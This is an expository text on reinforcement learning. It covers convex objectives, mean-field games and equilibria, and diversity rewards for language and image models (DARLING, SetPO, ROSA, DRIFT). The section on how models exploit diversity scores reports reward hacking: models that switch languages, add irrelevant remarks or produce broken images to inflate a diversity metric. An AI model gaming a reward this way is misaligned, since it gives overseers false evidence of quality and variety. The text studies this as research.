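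### When every run fails a goal that the average meets

A mixture can satisfy a goal on average without satisfying it in any single run. Suppose the robot at the junction makes six choices per run. All three policies below visit each room half the time on average, so their average occupancy measures all have an entropy of 0.69.

| Policy | Average entropy within a run |
|---|---|
| choose a room at the start and enter it every time | 0 |
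| toss a coin at every step | 0.60 |
| alternate between the rooms | 0.69 |

Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, object that most work optimises F(E[d]), the score of the average frequencies, although users often care about E[F(d)], the average score of the frequencies in each run. The two are equal for an ordinary reward, which is linear. For a concave goal such as entropy, F(E[d]) is at least as high as E[F(d)], so it can overstate how well a policy's runs score on average. If a user scores n runs together, the loss from optimising F(E[d]) instead shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n.

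In one experiment, a program explored three states in runs of six steps. The best policy for single runs used its memory of the run so far and visited the states evenly in every run. The best policy for the average over runs acted randomly in all three states, and some of its runs were uneven.

Memory makes the problem much harder. With three states, there are 729 possible sequences of length six and about 3.5 billion of length twenty. *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration* (Mutti, De Santi and Restelli, 2022) proves that finding the best policy with memory is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

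The objection applies to the mixtures the game produces. Hazan and colleagues' version draws one policy at the start of each run and keeps it, like the robot that always enters the same room. Converting the mixture into a single policy with π(a|s) = d(s, a)/d(s) leaves the average unchanged, but the robot then tosses a coin at every step. This raises the average entropy within a run from 0 to 0.60.

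A designer usually wants the goal to hold for the set of outputs that one person will use or judge. That set may come from a single run, as when a robot maps a building once or a trading strategy runs once with real money. For a dataset that combines thousands of runs, the goal needs to hold only on average across them.

A quota of half women and half men in biographies can apply to all of a system's output together or to each user's set. Suppose a teacher asks for ten biographies. If the generator chooses a woman or a man with equal probability each time, the teacher gets three women or fewer 17% of the time. If the developer assigns each user at random to a model that writes only about women or one that writes only about men, every teacher gets ten biographies of people of the same gender. Both systems meet the quota on average. To meet it for every teacher, a program could request five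 biographies of women and five of men.

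## How do many identical learners reach an equilibrium?

A quota concerns how often one program produces each kind of output, whereas a driver's travel time on a congested road depends on how often other drivers choose it. A navigation app that sends one driver down a side road barely changes the traffic, but if a million phones run the same app, its policy largely determines the traffic.

Modelling every other driver separately is impractical, because a thousand drivers choosing between two roads allow 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations of choices. Muller, Rowland and colleagues state in *Learning Equilibria in Mean-Field Games* (2022) that finding a best response generally becomes exponentially harder as the number of players grows. In the mid-2000s, Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions, and independently Minyi Huang, Roland Malhamé and Peter Caines, proposed a simplification called a mean-field game.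 It replaces the other players with a distribution m, such as the share of drivers on each road. A single "representative agent" faces an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, because one driver is too small a part of the total to change m.

The distribution also has to be one that such agents would produce. Starting from some m, one can repeat two steps:

1. Solve: find the best policy for an agent who faces m.
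2. Roll out: work out the distribution that results when everyone uses that policy.

An equilibrium is a distribution that these two steps return unchanged. Let J(π′, m_π) be the reward of an agent who uses π′ while everyone else uses π. The exploitability of π is the most that one agent could gain by switching:

φ(π) = max over π′ of J(π′, m_π) − J(π, m_π)

It is zero at an equilibrium, which is the same condition as stability in performative reinforcement learning if the other agents are treated as the environment that reacts. Makkar, Unger and colleagues (2026) prove in *Towards Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Massive Populations* that an equilibrium exists if there are finitely many states and actions and the rewards and transitions change continuously with the population.

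Mean-field control uses the same model, but one planner chooses a policy for everyone to maximise J(π, m_π), taking into account how the policy changes m. The planner's solution corresponds to the performative optimum.

### Pigou's two roads

A classic example named after the economist Arthur Pigou shows how far apart the two goals can be. One road always takes an hour. The other takes x hours, where x is the share of drivers on it. As long as anyone uses the first road, the second is faster, so at equilibrium everyone is on the second road and the trip takes an hour. A planner would minimise the average time

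C(x) = (1 − x) × 1 + x × x = 1 − x + x²

which is lowest at x = ½, where it is 0.75 hours. If each driver tosses a coin every morning, they all average 45 minutes. But any one of them could get that down to 30 minutes by always taking the second road, so the arrangement won't last if drivers are free to choose.

Frozen updates compare the roads at their current travel times. Moving a driver to the second road changes that driver's time by x − 1, which is never positive. The slope of C is 2x − 1, which is larger by x because it includes the delay that the extra driver causes for the others. Frozen updates leave this delay out. A toll worth x hours on the second road would make drivers count it, and the equilibrium would move to x = ½. Travel time and tolls together would still average the equivalent of an hour per driver, but a quarter of that would be toll revenue, which the operator could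 return to the drivers.

### AI agents with and without a coordinator

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) makes a similar comparison with language-model agents. In 77 scenarios, several users needed the same limited resource. Either one agent (the "coordinator") served all the users, or each user had a separate agent. The table shows results for two of the five models tested, in the setup where separate agents could message each other.

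| Shared resource | Measure | Opus 5: coordinator / team | Sonnet 5: coordinator / team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget for 4–16 researchers | value of finished jobs, relative to the best possible | 64% / 30% | 32% / 12% |
| Queue for merging code before a deadline | value of merged changes, relative to the best possible | 92% / 81% | 93% / 78% |
| Fully booked clinic | urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% / 71% | 74% / 65% |

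In a fourth setting, where agents arranged group meals and trips, the coordinator fulfilled one user's particular request about twice as often as the team did. Teams that couldn't send messages did much worse with the computing budget, reaching 7% and 2%. But in the clinic, where agents also shared patient notes, Opus 5 teams did better without messages.

Conflicting interests don't seem to explain most of the gap. As teams sharing the computing budget grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In the group bookings, the agent that placed the order often hadn't yet received the request. When Paliskara and colleagues told the clinic agents to insist on same-day appointments, act on information from other callers and book before ending the call, the Opus 5 team's success rate rose to 95%, higher than the coordinator's. Such advice wouldn't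 help Pigou's drivers, who already understand the situation and gain individually from taking the crowded road.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that separate agents can waste a shared resource, but weaker evidence that they had reached a bad equilibrium. The agents also weren't trained in these settings, so the results don't show what they would learn to do with practice.

### Why best responses overshoot

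Now suppose drivers choose between two identical roads, and the travel time on each, in hours, equals its share of the drivers. An even split is both the equilibrium and the planner's optimum, with a travel time of half an hour. But if 60% of drivers start on the left road, everyone's best response is to go right. The right road then has all the traffic, so everyone goes left, and the population alternates forever with a travel time of an hour. Starting with 51% on the left would cause the same jams, because the best response is to take the faster road however small its advantage.

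Fictitious play, a method from the 1950s, avoids this by responding to the average of all past populations.

| Round | Left share, average so far | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | all right |
| 2 | 30% | all left |
| 3 | 53% | all right |
| 4 | 40% | all left |
| 5 | 52% | all right |
| 6 | 43% | all left |

As with the robot's two rooms, the average response approaches an even split, but the individual responses never settle. Drivers who followed these on real roads would jam one road every day, so a developer should deploy the average policy, which chooses each road about half the time.

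Online mirror descent changes the policy itself gradually. It adds up the rewards each action has earned over the rounds, multiplies each total by a step size, and converts the results into probabilities with softmax. With a step size of 1, the share choosing left in this example falls from 60% to 55%, then 53%, then 51%.

### When crowding lowers the reward

Lasry and Lions identified a condition under which such methods can work, called monotonicity. In words, when the population shifts, rewards tend to fall where the crowd has grown and rise where it has shrunk. In symbols, for any two populations m and m′,

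Σ [ m(s, a) − m′(s, a) ] × [ R(s, a, m) − R(s, a, m′) ] ≤ 0

where m(s, a) is the share of the population that is in state s and takes action a. On the two equal roads, the reward is minus the travel time, and the sum is −2(x − x′)², where x and x′ are the left road's shares in the two populations.

If the sum is strictly negative whenever m and m′ differ, and the population doesn't affect the transitions, there is at most one equilibrium. The proof is short:

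1. Suppose m and m′ are both equilibria. Nobody facing m gains by switching to the behaviour in m′, so Σ (m − m′) R(m) ≥ 0.
2. Nobody facing m′ gains by switching to the behaviour in m, so Σ (m − m′) R(m′) ≤ 0.
3. Subtracting gives Σ (m − m′)(R(m) − R(m′)) ≥ 0, which contradicts strict monotonicity.

The condition fails when an option becomes more valuable as more people choose it. Suppose a messaging app is worth 4x to each user if a share x of people use it, while a rival is always worth 3. There is an equilibrium where everyone uses the first app and gets 4, and another where everyone uses the rival and gets 3. If fewer than 75% start on the first app, best responses lead to the worse equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán notes that independent learners with some noise tend to select the "risk-dominant" equilibrium even if another is worth more. Here the risk-dominant equilibrium is the rival app,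 because it is the better choice for someone who thinks the others are equally likely to use either.

A monotone game can still have a poor equilibrium. Pigou's roads satisfy the strict condition, but the average travel time at their only equilibrium is a third longer than in the planner's solution. Some methods also fail to converge under the weak condition, which allows the sum to be zero. With pairwise rewards, the antisymmetric part of the payoff matrix adds nothing to the sum, so rock-paper-scissors satisfies the weak condition, but frozen updates go in circles. *Monotone Inclusion Approach to Weakly Monotone Discrete-Time Finite-Horizon Mean-Field Games* (2026) develops a method for finding equilibria under the weak condition.

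### What an entropy bonus changes

Another remedy for overshooting is to make the response less decisive. If agents receive an entropy bonus with weight δ, called the temperature, their best response is a softmax: they choose each road with probability proportional to exp(−time/δ). On the two equal roads, a left share of x leads to a left share of

1 / ( 1 + exp( (2x − 1)/δ ) )

in the next round. The slope of this function is never steeper than 1/(2δ). If δ is above 0.5, each round therefore brings any two populations closer together, and Banach's theorem guarantees convergence, as it did for retraining. At δ = 1, the left share goes from 60% to 45%, 52% and 49%. At δ = 0.1, it goes from 60% to 12% and then to over 99.9%, and continues to alternate.

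Akbaş, Saldı and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion*, prove a general version for agents who move between states indefinitely and care about their long-run average reward. The proof follows a small change in the population around the loop:

1. The change alters the value of each action by at most C times its size, whatever the temperature.
2. Softmax turns this into a change in action probabilities of at most C/(2δ) times the original change.
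3. The new action probabilities and the population's direct effect on the transitions both alter the next population, each by at most K times the change that causes it.
4. At least a share ε of the next-state probability is the same for all states, actions and populations, so any existing difference between two populations shrinks to at most 1 − ε of its size.

Together, one round multiplies the distance between two populations by at most

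1 − ε + K + KC/(2δ)

If K is below ε, a high enough temperature makes this less than 1. There is then exactly one equilibrium population, and the loop converges to it from any starting point. If K is at least ε, the proof fails at every temperature.

In the paper's example, network users choose between a stable route that costs 0.50 and another that costs 0.20. A good connection is worth 1, and congestion makes good connections rarer for everyone. The theorem requires a temperature above 0.79. At a temperature of 2, the loop converged to an equilibrium in 20 rounds. In that equilibrium, users choose the stable route 47% of the time when their connection is good and 48% of the time when it is bad.

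Without the entropy bonus, users would never choose the stable route. It costs 0.30 more, but its better chance of a good connection is worth only about 0.08 to a user with a good connection and 0.16 to one with a bad connection. If everyone always took the cheap route, the average reward would be about 0.39. At the regularised equilibrium it is 0.32, and the entropy bonus makes up about four fifths of the total objective. The example confirms that the method converges, but does not show that the method was needed. The cheap route is best at every level of congestion, so ordinary best responses would also have converged.

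The distortion can also help. On Pigou's roads, a temperature of 1 leaves 60% of drivers on the second road, and the average time is 0.76 hours. This is close to the planner's 0.75 because random choices keep some drivers off the congested second road. If the second road always took half an hour, the same temperature would put 38% of drivers on the slower first road for no benefit.

### When one learner's goal is a game

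An exploring robot that maximises the entropy of its occupancy measure has no other agents to respond to. Geist, Pérolat and colleagues (2022), in *Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning*, show that its problem is nevertheless equivalent to a mean-field game. Let F be the concave function to maximise and d the occupancy measure. Now imagine a large population with occupancy measure d, in which each agent receives the reward

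R(·, d) = ∇F(d)

For entropy, this is the −log d(s) reward again, so everyone prefers the emptier rooms.

Geist and colleagues prove that the game is monotone exactly when F is concave, and that its equilibria are then exactly the maximisers of F. The second result follows from the condition for a maximum. A concave F is at its maximum at d if and only if no achievable direction leads uphill:

∇F(d) · (d′ − d) ≤ 0 for every achievable d′

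If ∇F(d) is the reward, this inequality also means that no agent can gain by switching from d to d′, which is the definition of an equilibrium.

The population is playing a potential game, with F as the potential. Pigou's drivers are too, but their choices minimise (1 − x) + x²/2, whereas a planner would minimise the average time, (1 − x) + x². The drivers give congestion half its proper weight, just as frozen updates gave half weight to the dinner recommender's variety bonus. The toll makes their incentives follow the slope of the average time. In convex reinforcement learning, the designer sets the reward, so the incentives can follow the slope of F from the start.

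Under this equivalence, Hazan and colleagues' method for maximising entropy, which repeatedly trains a policy on the current ∇F and adds it to a mixture, is fictitious play. Both are versions of the Frank–Wolfe method from optimisation, which repeatedly finds the best point for a linear approximation of F and averages it into the current solution. Geist and colleagues used this connection to prove the first convergence rate for fictitious play in discrete rounds in these games. After T rounds, the gap between F and its maximum is at most proportional to 1/T, and exploitability is at most proportional to 1/√T. The proof requires rewards that change at a bounded rate as d changes. The entropy reward, −log d(s), changes arbitrarily fast as d(s) approaches zero, so the proof needs a slightly smoothed version of entropy.

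They also tried online mirror descent, previously a method for games, on a small maze of four rooms. It improved the objective much faster than fictitious play when the task was to maximise entropy or match a target distribution, and it also did better on a task with constraints and one with several rewards. No agent could match the target distribution exactly, because it consisted of disconnected squares and the agent had to cross the space between them. The best achievable score was therefore unknown, but they could still use exploitability to measure how close each solution was to the optimum. The algorithms were given an exact model of the maze, so these results don't cover learning from samples.

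### Hard games and large populations

Without a condition like monotonicity or contraction, equilibria can be hard to find even when a distribution replaces the individual learners. Yardim, Goldman and He (2024), in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, prove that the problem is PPAD-complete, and therefore as hard in general as finding a Nash equilibrium with finitely many players. This holds even if the population affects only the rewards, and only linearly.

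One response is to aim for a weaker equilibrium, called a coarse correlated equilibrium. Suppose a traffic service randomly picks a split of drivers across routes each day and tells each driver which route to take. This is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no driver would do better on average by ignoring the service and committing to some other policy in advance. It is the counterpart of a stable mixture in performative prediction. Muller and colleagues approximate it using no-regret learning.

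A mean-field solution may also be wrong for a finite group, in which shares vary by chance. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine identically prompted agents choose between two services without seeing one another's choices. One service can complete six jobs and the other two. If all nine choose the larger service, as sometimes happened, only six jobs get done. At the symmetric equilibrium, each agent chooses the larger service with probability 0.81, and the group completes 7.29 jobs on average. Even the best shared probability, about 0.74, raises the average only to 7.40, because independent choices often leave one service with spare capacity. With 9,000 agents and a thousand times the capacity, the shares would vary so little that the equilibrium would almost always use both services fully.

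Over many steps, however, chance deviations can grow. Yardim and colleagues show that in the worst case, the number of agents needed for a mean-field solution to be useful doubles with each additional step. Ignoring constant factors, this means about a million agents for 20 steps and a trillion for 40. For stationary populations, their worst case depends on the discount factor. At 0.9, halving the error can take about 96 times as many agents. If the transitions never amplify differences between populations, the error shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of agents, so halving it takes at most four times as many.

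The distribution may also be too large to estimate. Makkar and colleagues therefore assume that rewards and transitions depend on the population only through a short summary, which a program can learn. Their routing game has 400 combinations of a trip and a route, but travel times depend only on the traffic on 56 road segments. With networks of equal size, a program that learned a summary predicted rewards better and found policies closer to equilibrium than programs that didn't fully use this structure. With enough data, it came close to a program given the true distribution.

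The game had only one step. In a longer game, the value of setting off now depends on traffic later in the trip, so a summary of current traffic isn't enough.

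## Do diversity rewards keep language models varied?

Under a diversity reward, the more often a language model gives an answer, the less reward it receives for that answer. Developers use such rewards because ordinary reinforcement learning often leaves a model with only a few answers to each prompt, even when many others would be just as good.

### How a small reward gap removes a good answer

Expected reward alone gives a model no reason to keep a second-best answer. The usual safeguard is the KL penalty, which has a known optimum:

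π\*(y) = π_ref(y) exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, derive it roughly as follows:

1. Taking logarithms of the formula gives r(y) = β log( π\*(y)/π_ref(y) ) + β log Z.
2. Substituting this into the objective E[ r(y) − β log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) ] cancels π_ref and leaves β log Z − β KL(π‖π\*).
3. Z doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π\*. So π\* is the only optimum.

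In 2022, Tomasz Korbak and colleagues interpreted this as Bayesian updating, with the original model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. Work from 2025 and 2026 has focused on how little variety the formula can leave.

Suppose a model starts out suggesting lentil curry and chickpea curry equally often. Users like them equally, but a slightly inaccurate reward model scores the lentil curry 0.80 and the chickpea curry 0.78.

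| β | Share of chickpea curry at the optimum |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 45% |
| 0.01 | 12% |
| 0.001 | about 1 in 485 million |

If the two rewards were exactly equal, the penalty would keep the original proportions at any β, so a good answer that started at one in a thousand would stay that rare relative to the others.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum gives a positive probability to every answer the original model could produce, and concludes that the model cannot collapse. This is true only in a technical sense, because an answer with a probability of 1 in 485 million would almost never be sampled.

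A larger β helps preserve variety but can lower accuracy. In *PrAg-PO* (2026), GRPO with a coefficient of 0.04 took longer to collapse but was much less accurate than the paper's own method, which varies the prompt templates. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds a similar trade-off and adds that staying close to the original model preserves useful variety if that model is capable, but mainly slows learning if it is weak.

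The KL penalty also detects missing answers poorly, because it averages over what the current model writes. Completely dropping one of two equally common answers adds at most log 2, or about 0.69, to KL(π‖π_ref). The reverse divergence, KL(π_ref‖π), averages over what the original model wrote and grows without limit as the answer disappears. *ARMOR* (2026) tracked both during training. Raising the penalty's weight, β, sharply reduced KL(π‖π_ref), but KL(π_ref‖π) fell much more slowly, so models were still losing answers that the original model gave.

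Two features of real training make this worse. Liu and colleagues point out that an answer the model never samples does not affect the gradient, so the penalty cannot raise its probability again. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers networks that cannot represent the ideal distribution exactly. For these networks, when β is small, a narrow policy that is right slightly more often scores higher than a varied one, however far the narrow policy is from the original model.

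*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome. This makes a model choose outcomes in proportion to their rewards, so a dinner recommender with rewards of 1.0 for curry, 0.8 for pasta and 0.5 for soup would suggest curry 43% of the time, pasta 35% and soup 22%. The method depends on the frozen-reward gradient, which treats the divided rewards as constants. If outcome y has probability p(y) and reward r(y), the expected score is Σ p(y) r(y)/p(y) = Σ r(y). This is the same for every policy that gives each outcome a nonzero probability, so the full gradient is zero. The frozen-reward gradient is instead the gradient of Σ r(y) log p(y), which is highest when p is proportional to r.

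### Multiplying quality by difference

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, introduced a method called DARLING. It samples a group of n answers to a prompt and gives answer i the reward

r(yᵢ) × (share of the other n − 1 answers that differ from yᵢ in meaning)

A trained classifier determines whether two answers differ in meaning. Suppose a model writes four jokes about programming, and two of them make the same pun on "bug". Each of those two differs from two of the other three jokes, so its quality score is multiplied by 2/3. The other two jokes keep their full scores. A repeated pun with a quality score of 0.9 then earns 0.6, less than a unique joke with a quality score of 0.7.

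For general requests, the researchers trained two Llama models on 10,000 prompts from real users, using a reward model to judge quality. For maths, they trained Qwen3 models on 10,000 problems with checkable answers. AlpacaEval uses another language model to judge which of two answers is better. NoveltyBench counts how many answers to the same prompt differ in meaning.

| Model | Measure | Before training | GRPO | DARLING |
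|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | quality: AlpacaEval win rate | 31.9% | 48.7% | 55.2% |
| Llama 8B | variety: distinct answers, NoveltyBench | 5.28 | 2.08 | 5.49 |
| Llama 70B | quality: AlpacaEval win rate | 44.6% | 73.3% | 80.4% |
| Llama 70B | variety: distinct answers, NoveltyBench | 2.95 | 2.31 | 4.26 |
| Qwen3 4B | quality: maths problems solved on one attempt | 14.3% | 23.4% | 26.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | variety: maths problems solved at least once in 128 attempts | 50.2% | 53.4% | 61.0% |

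The original 70B model suggested Amazon all four times it was asked where to shop for a leather wallet. After training with DARLING, it suggested Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and then Bellroy again for a different reason.

Part of the quality gain comes from another change in DARLING, which stops dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation because this division magnifies noise when the rewards are close together. That change alone raised the 8B model's win rate from 48.7% to 52.6%, more than half of the total improvement. On a set of creative-writing prompts, it accounted for nearly all of the gain, with GRPO scoring 61.1%, GRPO without the division 68.1%, and DARLING 68.8%. But it can't explain the variety, since GRPO without the division produced only 2.28 distinct answers.

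On a set of hard prompts, the 8B model's win rate was lower with DARLING (31.1%) than with GRPO (33.9%), although the error margins overlap.

The NoveltyBench scores are not fully independent of the training, because DARLING's classifier learned from the same human judgments as the benchmark's classifier. The maths results are better evidence, because an automatic checker marked the answers, and attempts that were more varied solved more problems. The 14B model also improved, by 1.9 percentage points with one attempt per problem and by 10.2 points with 128 attempts.

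GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, object that multiplying reward by the difference between samples can rank a less accurate policy above a more accurate one. Suppose answers A and B are right and C is wrong. A model that always answers A scores zero because its samples never differ, while a model that answers A half the time and C half the time scores 0.25 despite being less accurate. An even split between A and B still scores highest, at 0.5.

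If A is the only right answer and the model gives it with probability a, the expected score is a(1 − a), which is highest when the model is wrong half the time. DARLING's updates don't stop at that point, because GRPO treats the measured rewards as fixed and so roughly follows the frozen-reward gradient. A earns 1 − a on average and a wrong answer such as C earns nothing, so training keeps making A more likely. The full gradient would make the model worse by lowering a whenever it was above 1/2.

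### Crediting an answer for what it adds to the set

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SetPO*, a different group from DARLING's, score the variety of the whole set first. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers, from which the method computes a similarity between 0 and 1 for every pair. If mᵢ is the average similarity of answer i to the others, then

D(set) = average of −log(1 + mᵢ)

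sᵢ = D(set) − D(set without answer i)

SetPO adds λsᵢ to the GRPO advantage, where sᵢ is the change in D from including response i. Suppose three of four dinner suggestions are identical and the fourth is completely different. D is −0.38 for the full set. Removing the unusual suggestion would lower D to −0.69, so that suggestion gets a credit of +0.31. Removing one of the duplicates would raise D to −0.27, so each duplicate gets −0.11.

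SetPO's credit includes both parts of the full gradient, which are how unusual an answer is and how much less unusual it makes the others. DARLING's reward includes only the first. However, SetPO adds its credit whether or not the answer is correct, so λ determines how much reward a wrong answer can gain by being unusual.

In the main experiment, models were trained on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and then tested on six maths tests. The table shows accuracy on one attempt, averaged over five training runs, when SetPO is added to GRPO and to DAPO, a refinement of GRPO.

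| Model | GRPO | GRPO with SetPO | DAPO | DAPO with SetPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 43.4% | 46.7% | 44.7% | 46.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 47.2% | 52.8% | 51.7% | 53.8% |

The 7B model's largest gains over GRPO included those on the harder competitions. On problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), its accuracy rose from 15.4% to 21.6%. A 32B model gained almost 5 percentage points on each of the 2024 and 2025 exams.

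The clearest test of variety was Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Many targets have several solutions, and a program can check them all. A 3B model trained with seven samples per prompt found at least two different correct solutions to 415 puzzles, compared with 351 under GRPO. On those puzzles, it averaged 3.5 solutions, compared with 2.3 under GRPO.

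Rewarding unusual answers can thus raise accuracy even when the user wants only one correct solution. This is probably because a model that keeps trying several approaches during training has more chances to find one that works. None of these experiments used a model near the frontier, so it is unclear how much the leading models would gain.

### Variety from doubt about the reward

An entropy bonus gives some probability to every answer, including terrible ones, and a diversity bonus requires someone to decide what counts as different. GX-Chen and colleagues instead start from the observation that developers rarely know the right reward. If developers don't know whether a user wants pasta or curry, offering some of each is sensible.

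Their method, called ROSA, replaces the single reward with a probability distribution over reward functions R. It samples n answers and scores the set by its best answer under each R:

J(π) = E[ max( R(y₁), …, R(yₙ) ) ]

Maximising the objective requires varied answers only if it scores the best of n answers and there are many rewards. With one known reward, always giving the best answer remains optimal even if only the best of n counts. If there are many rewards but each answer is scored on its own, the objective is a plain average, so some deterministic policy maximises it.

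Suppose each user wants exactly one dish. If a share αᵢ of users want dish i and the model suggests it with probability pᵢ, the chance that it appears among n suggestions is 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. The objective is therefore

J = Σ αᵢ [ 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ ]

If all tastes are equally common, the best policy suggests every dish equally often for any n of 2 or more. With unequal tastes, the formula that GX-Chen and colleagues derive gives results that depend on n:

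| Dish | Users who want it | Best share, n = 2 | Best share, n = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| pasta | 60% | 67% | 41% |
| curry | 30% | 33% | 35% |
| soup | 10% | 0% | 24% |

When the model makes two suggestions, using one for soup loses more satisfied pasta and curry lovers than it gains soup lovers. When it makes eight, pasta and curry are already likely to appear, so the model suggests soup at a higher rate than the share of users who want it. A developer who trains on sets of eight but shows each user one suggestion would serve the majority worse than by always suggesting pasta.

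One experiment used two opposite rewards to train a small model. The first favoured numbers with the same parity (odd or even) as the last number in the prompt, and the second favoured the opposite parity. These rewards cancel on average, so the model learned nothing from ordinary training, and a multiplicative diversity bonus didn't help. With ROSA, the model learned to produce both kinds of answer.

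A second experiment used four rewards, each given for a correct maths solution within a different range of lengths. Ordinary training produced mostly solutions of 400 to 1,600 characters, while ROSA produced solutions in all four ranges and solved as many problems overall.

The third experiment tested unreliable judges. Eight judges each had a target answer for every problem, but only six, three or one of them had the right target, depending on the run, with no indication of which. A 2B model trained with ROSA did better than one trained on the average reward, and better than methods that use the lowest judge's score or subtract a penalty for disagreement. When most judges are wrong in different ways, keeping several candidate answers avoids committing to a wrong judge's target.

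ROSA still needs someone to specify the uncertainty about the reward. If a single reward gives 1 to every correct solution, ROSA doesn't favor producing two solutions over one. The developer has to write a separate reward for each kind of answer worth keeping, which is much like deciding which answers count as different.

### Does a diversity bonus leave the best policy unchanged?

Two papers claim that diversity rewards keep a model's outputs varied. Liu and colleagues make the claim for DRIFT, a method for training image generators. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) makes it for language models that answer questions from several people's perspectives. Both rely on a theorem from *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999).

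According to the theorem, a developer can reward each step from state s to state s′ with an extra γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) without changing which policies are best. Φ, called the potential, can be any fixed function of the state. The reason is that the extra rewards cancel along the way. Over an episode of T steps, they add up to

γᵀ Φ(final state) − Φ(first state)

The policy can't influence the first state. If the episode never ends, the other term shrinks to zero. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* that if the episode does end, this term must not depend on the policy's actions either. Setting the potential of every final state to zero is enough to ensure this.

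DRIFT doesn't meet this condition. An image generator starts from random noise and refines it step by step. DRIFT's potential is the average difference between an image and the others in its group, and it is zero for the initial noise. The sum is therefore γᵀ times the finished image's average difference from the others, which is a bonus for ending up with an unusual image. Such a bonus can change the best policy. In the dinner recommender example, a bonus of 0.25 for differing suggestions moved the optimum from 100% curry to 70%.

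The proof also treats the potential as a fixed function of the image, but the potential depends on what else the current policy generates. The same image can therefore receive a large bonus early in training and almost none later.

If DRIFT satisfied the theorem, its bonus would have no effect, because GRPO compares the total rewards of finished images in a group, and a valid potential would add the same amount to each total. In DRIFT's experiments, too large a bonus held back the main reward, as one would expect if the bonus changes the objective.

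Wang and colleagues set the final potential to zero in their proof, so their bonus would add the same constant to the reward for every answer to a question. The next proof in their paper contradicts this, because it relies on the bonus giving different rewards to equally correct answers so that GRPO still has something to learn from.

The diversity bonus is the average of eight features of a single response, such as its vocabulary and sentence lengths. Because it doesn't compare responses, it is an ordinary fixed reward, and a model could maximise it by writing the same elaborate response every time.

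The bonus seems to have helped anyway. Three of the four models were more accurate on all six main tests than after the same training without it. The fourth, a 7B model, improved on four tests, but its accuracy fell from 69.5% to 66.8% on ethical questions and from 69.4% to 66.9% on common-sense questions. Responses to questions about global issues contained an average of 2.07 distinct opinions, up from 1.73 without the bonus.

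A developer who wants lasting variety shouldn't want the theorem to apply, because a bonus that preserves the set of best policies also preserves any repetitive ones in it. If always suggesting curry was among the best policies before the bonus, it still is afterward. Such a bonus can only help a program explore during training. One method that Forbes and colleagues describe gradually reduces the bonus to zero, after which nothing protects the variety it produced.

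### How models exploit diversity scores

A model can raise a diversity score without offering the user any real choice. One version of DARLING replaced the classifier with a count of four-word sequences that appear in no other answer. On maths problems, the model learned to switch languages or add remarks about the problem's difficulty. Multiplying the diversity score by quality didn't prevent this, because a correct answer followed by irrelevant text is still correct. Accuracy on one attempt was 22.5%, compared with 23.4% for GRPO without any diversity reward and 26.9% for the version with the classifier.

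The same kind of measure can also miss a collapse in variety. When the 70B Llama model was trained with GRPO, the share of distinct four-word sequences rose from 91.7% to 94.6%, while the number of answers that differed in meaning fell from 2.95 to 2.31.

Entropy measured word by word has a related weakness. According to the SetPO paper, it adds up over an answer, so longer answers can score higher without being more original. Rewarding entropy can also destabilise training. When Wang and colleagues tried an entropy bonus, the model deteriorated after about 70 steps.

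An image model can also earn a diversity bonus by producing noisy or broken pictures, which look very different from the rest. DRIFT caps the bonus for this reason. It measures difference with DreamSim, a model trained to match human judgments of visual similarity, and uses three other measures as a check. The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older image generator, with a main reward that predicts which pictures people prefer.

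| Measure | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with KL penalty | DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main reward | 0.27 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| DreamSim diversity (used in training) | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| CLIP diversity (another image model) | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Recall (coverage of the original model's images) | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Vendi score (effective number of different images) | 79 | 37 | 44 | 45 |

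DRIFT clearly beat the KL penalty on the main reward and on the measure it trained on. It also did better on CLIP diversity, but the difference on the last two measures was tiny. Some of the apparent variety may therefore be specific to what DreamSim measures. All the trained versions were far less varied than the original model. DRIFT also adds noise to the prompts and discards images with outlying features during training, so the bonus explains only part of the improvement.

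DARLING's classifier resisted manipulation best in these experiments, since training on it improved both the maths results and the number of distinct answers. But it was tested in only one training run per model, on prompts like those it had learned from. Countdown's measure is the hardest to game because a program counts the different solutions and checks that each is correct, but no such program exists for essays or dinner suggestions.

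## What happens when a model is rewarded for agreeing with itself?

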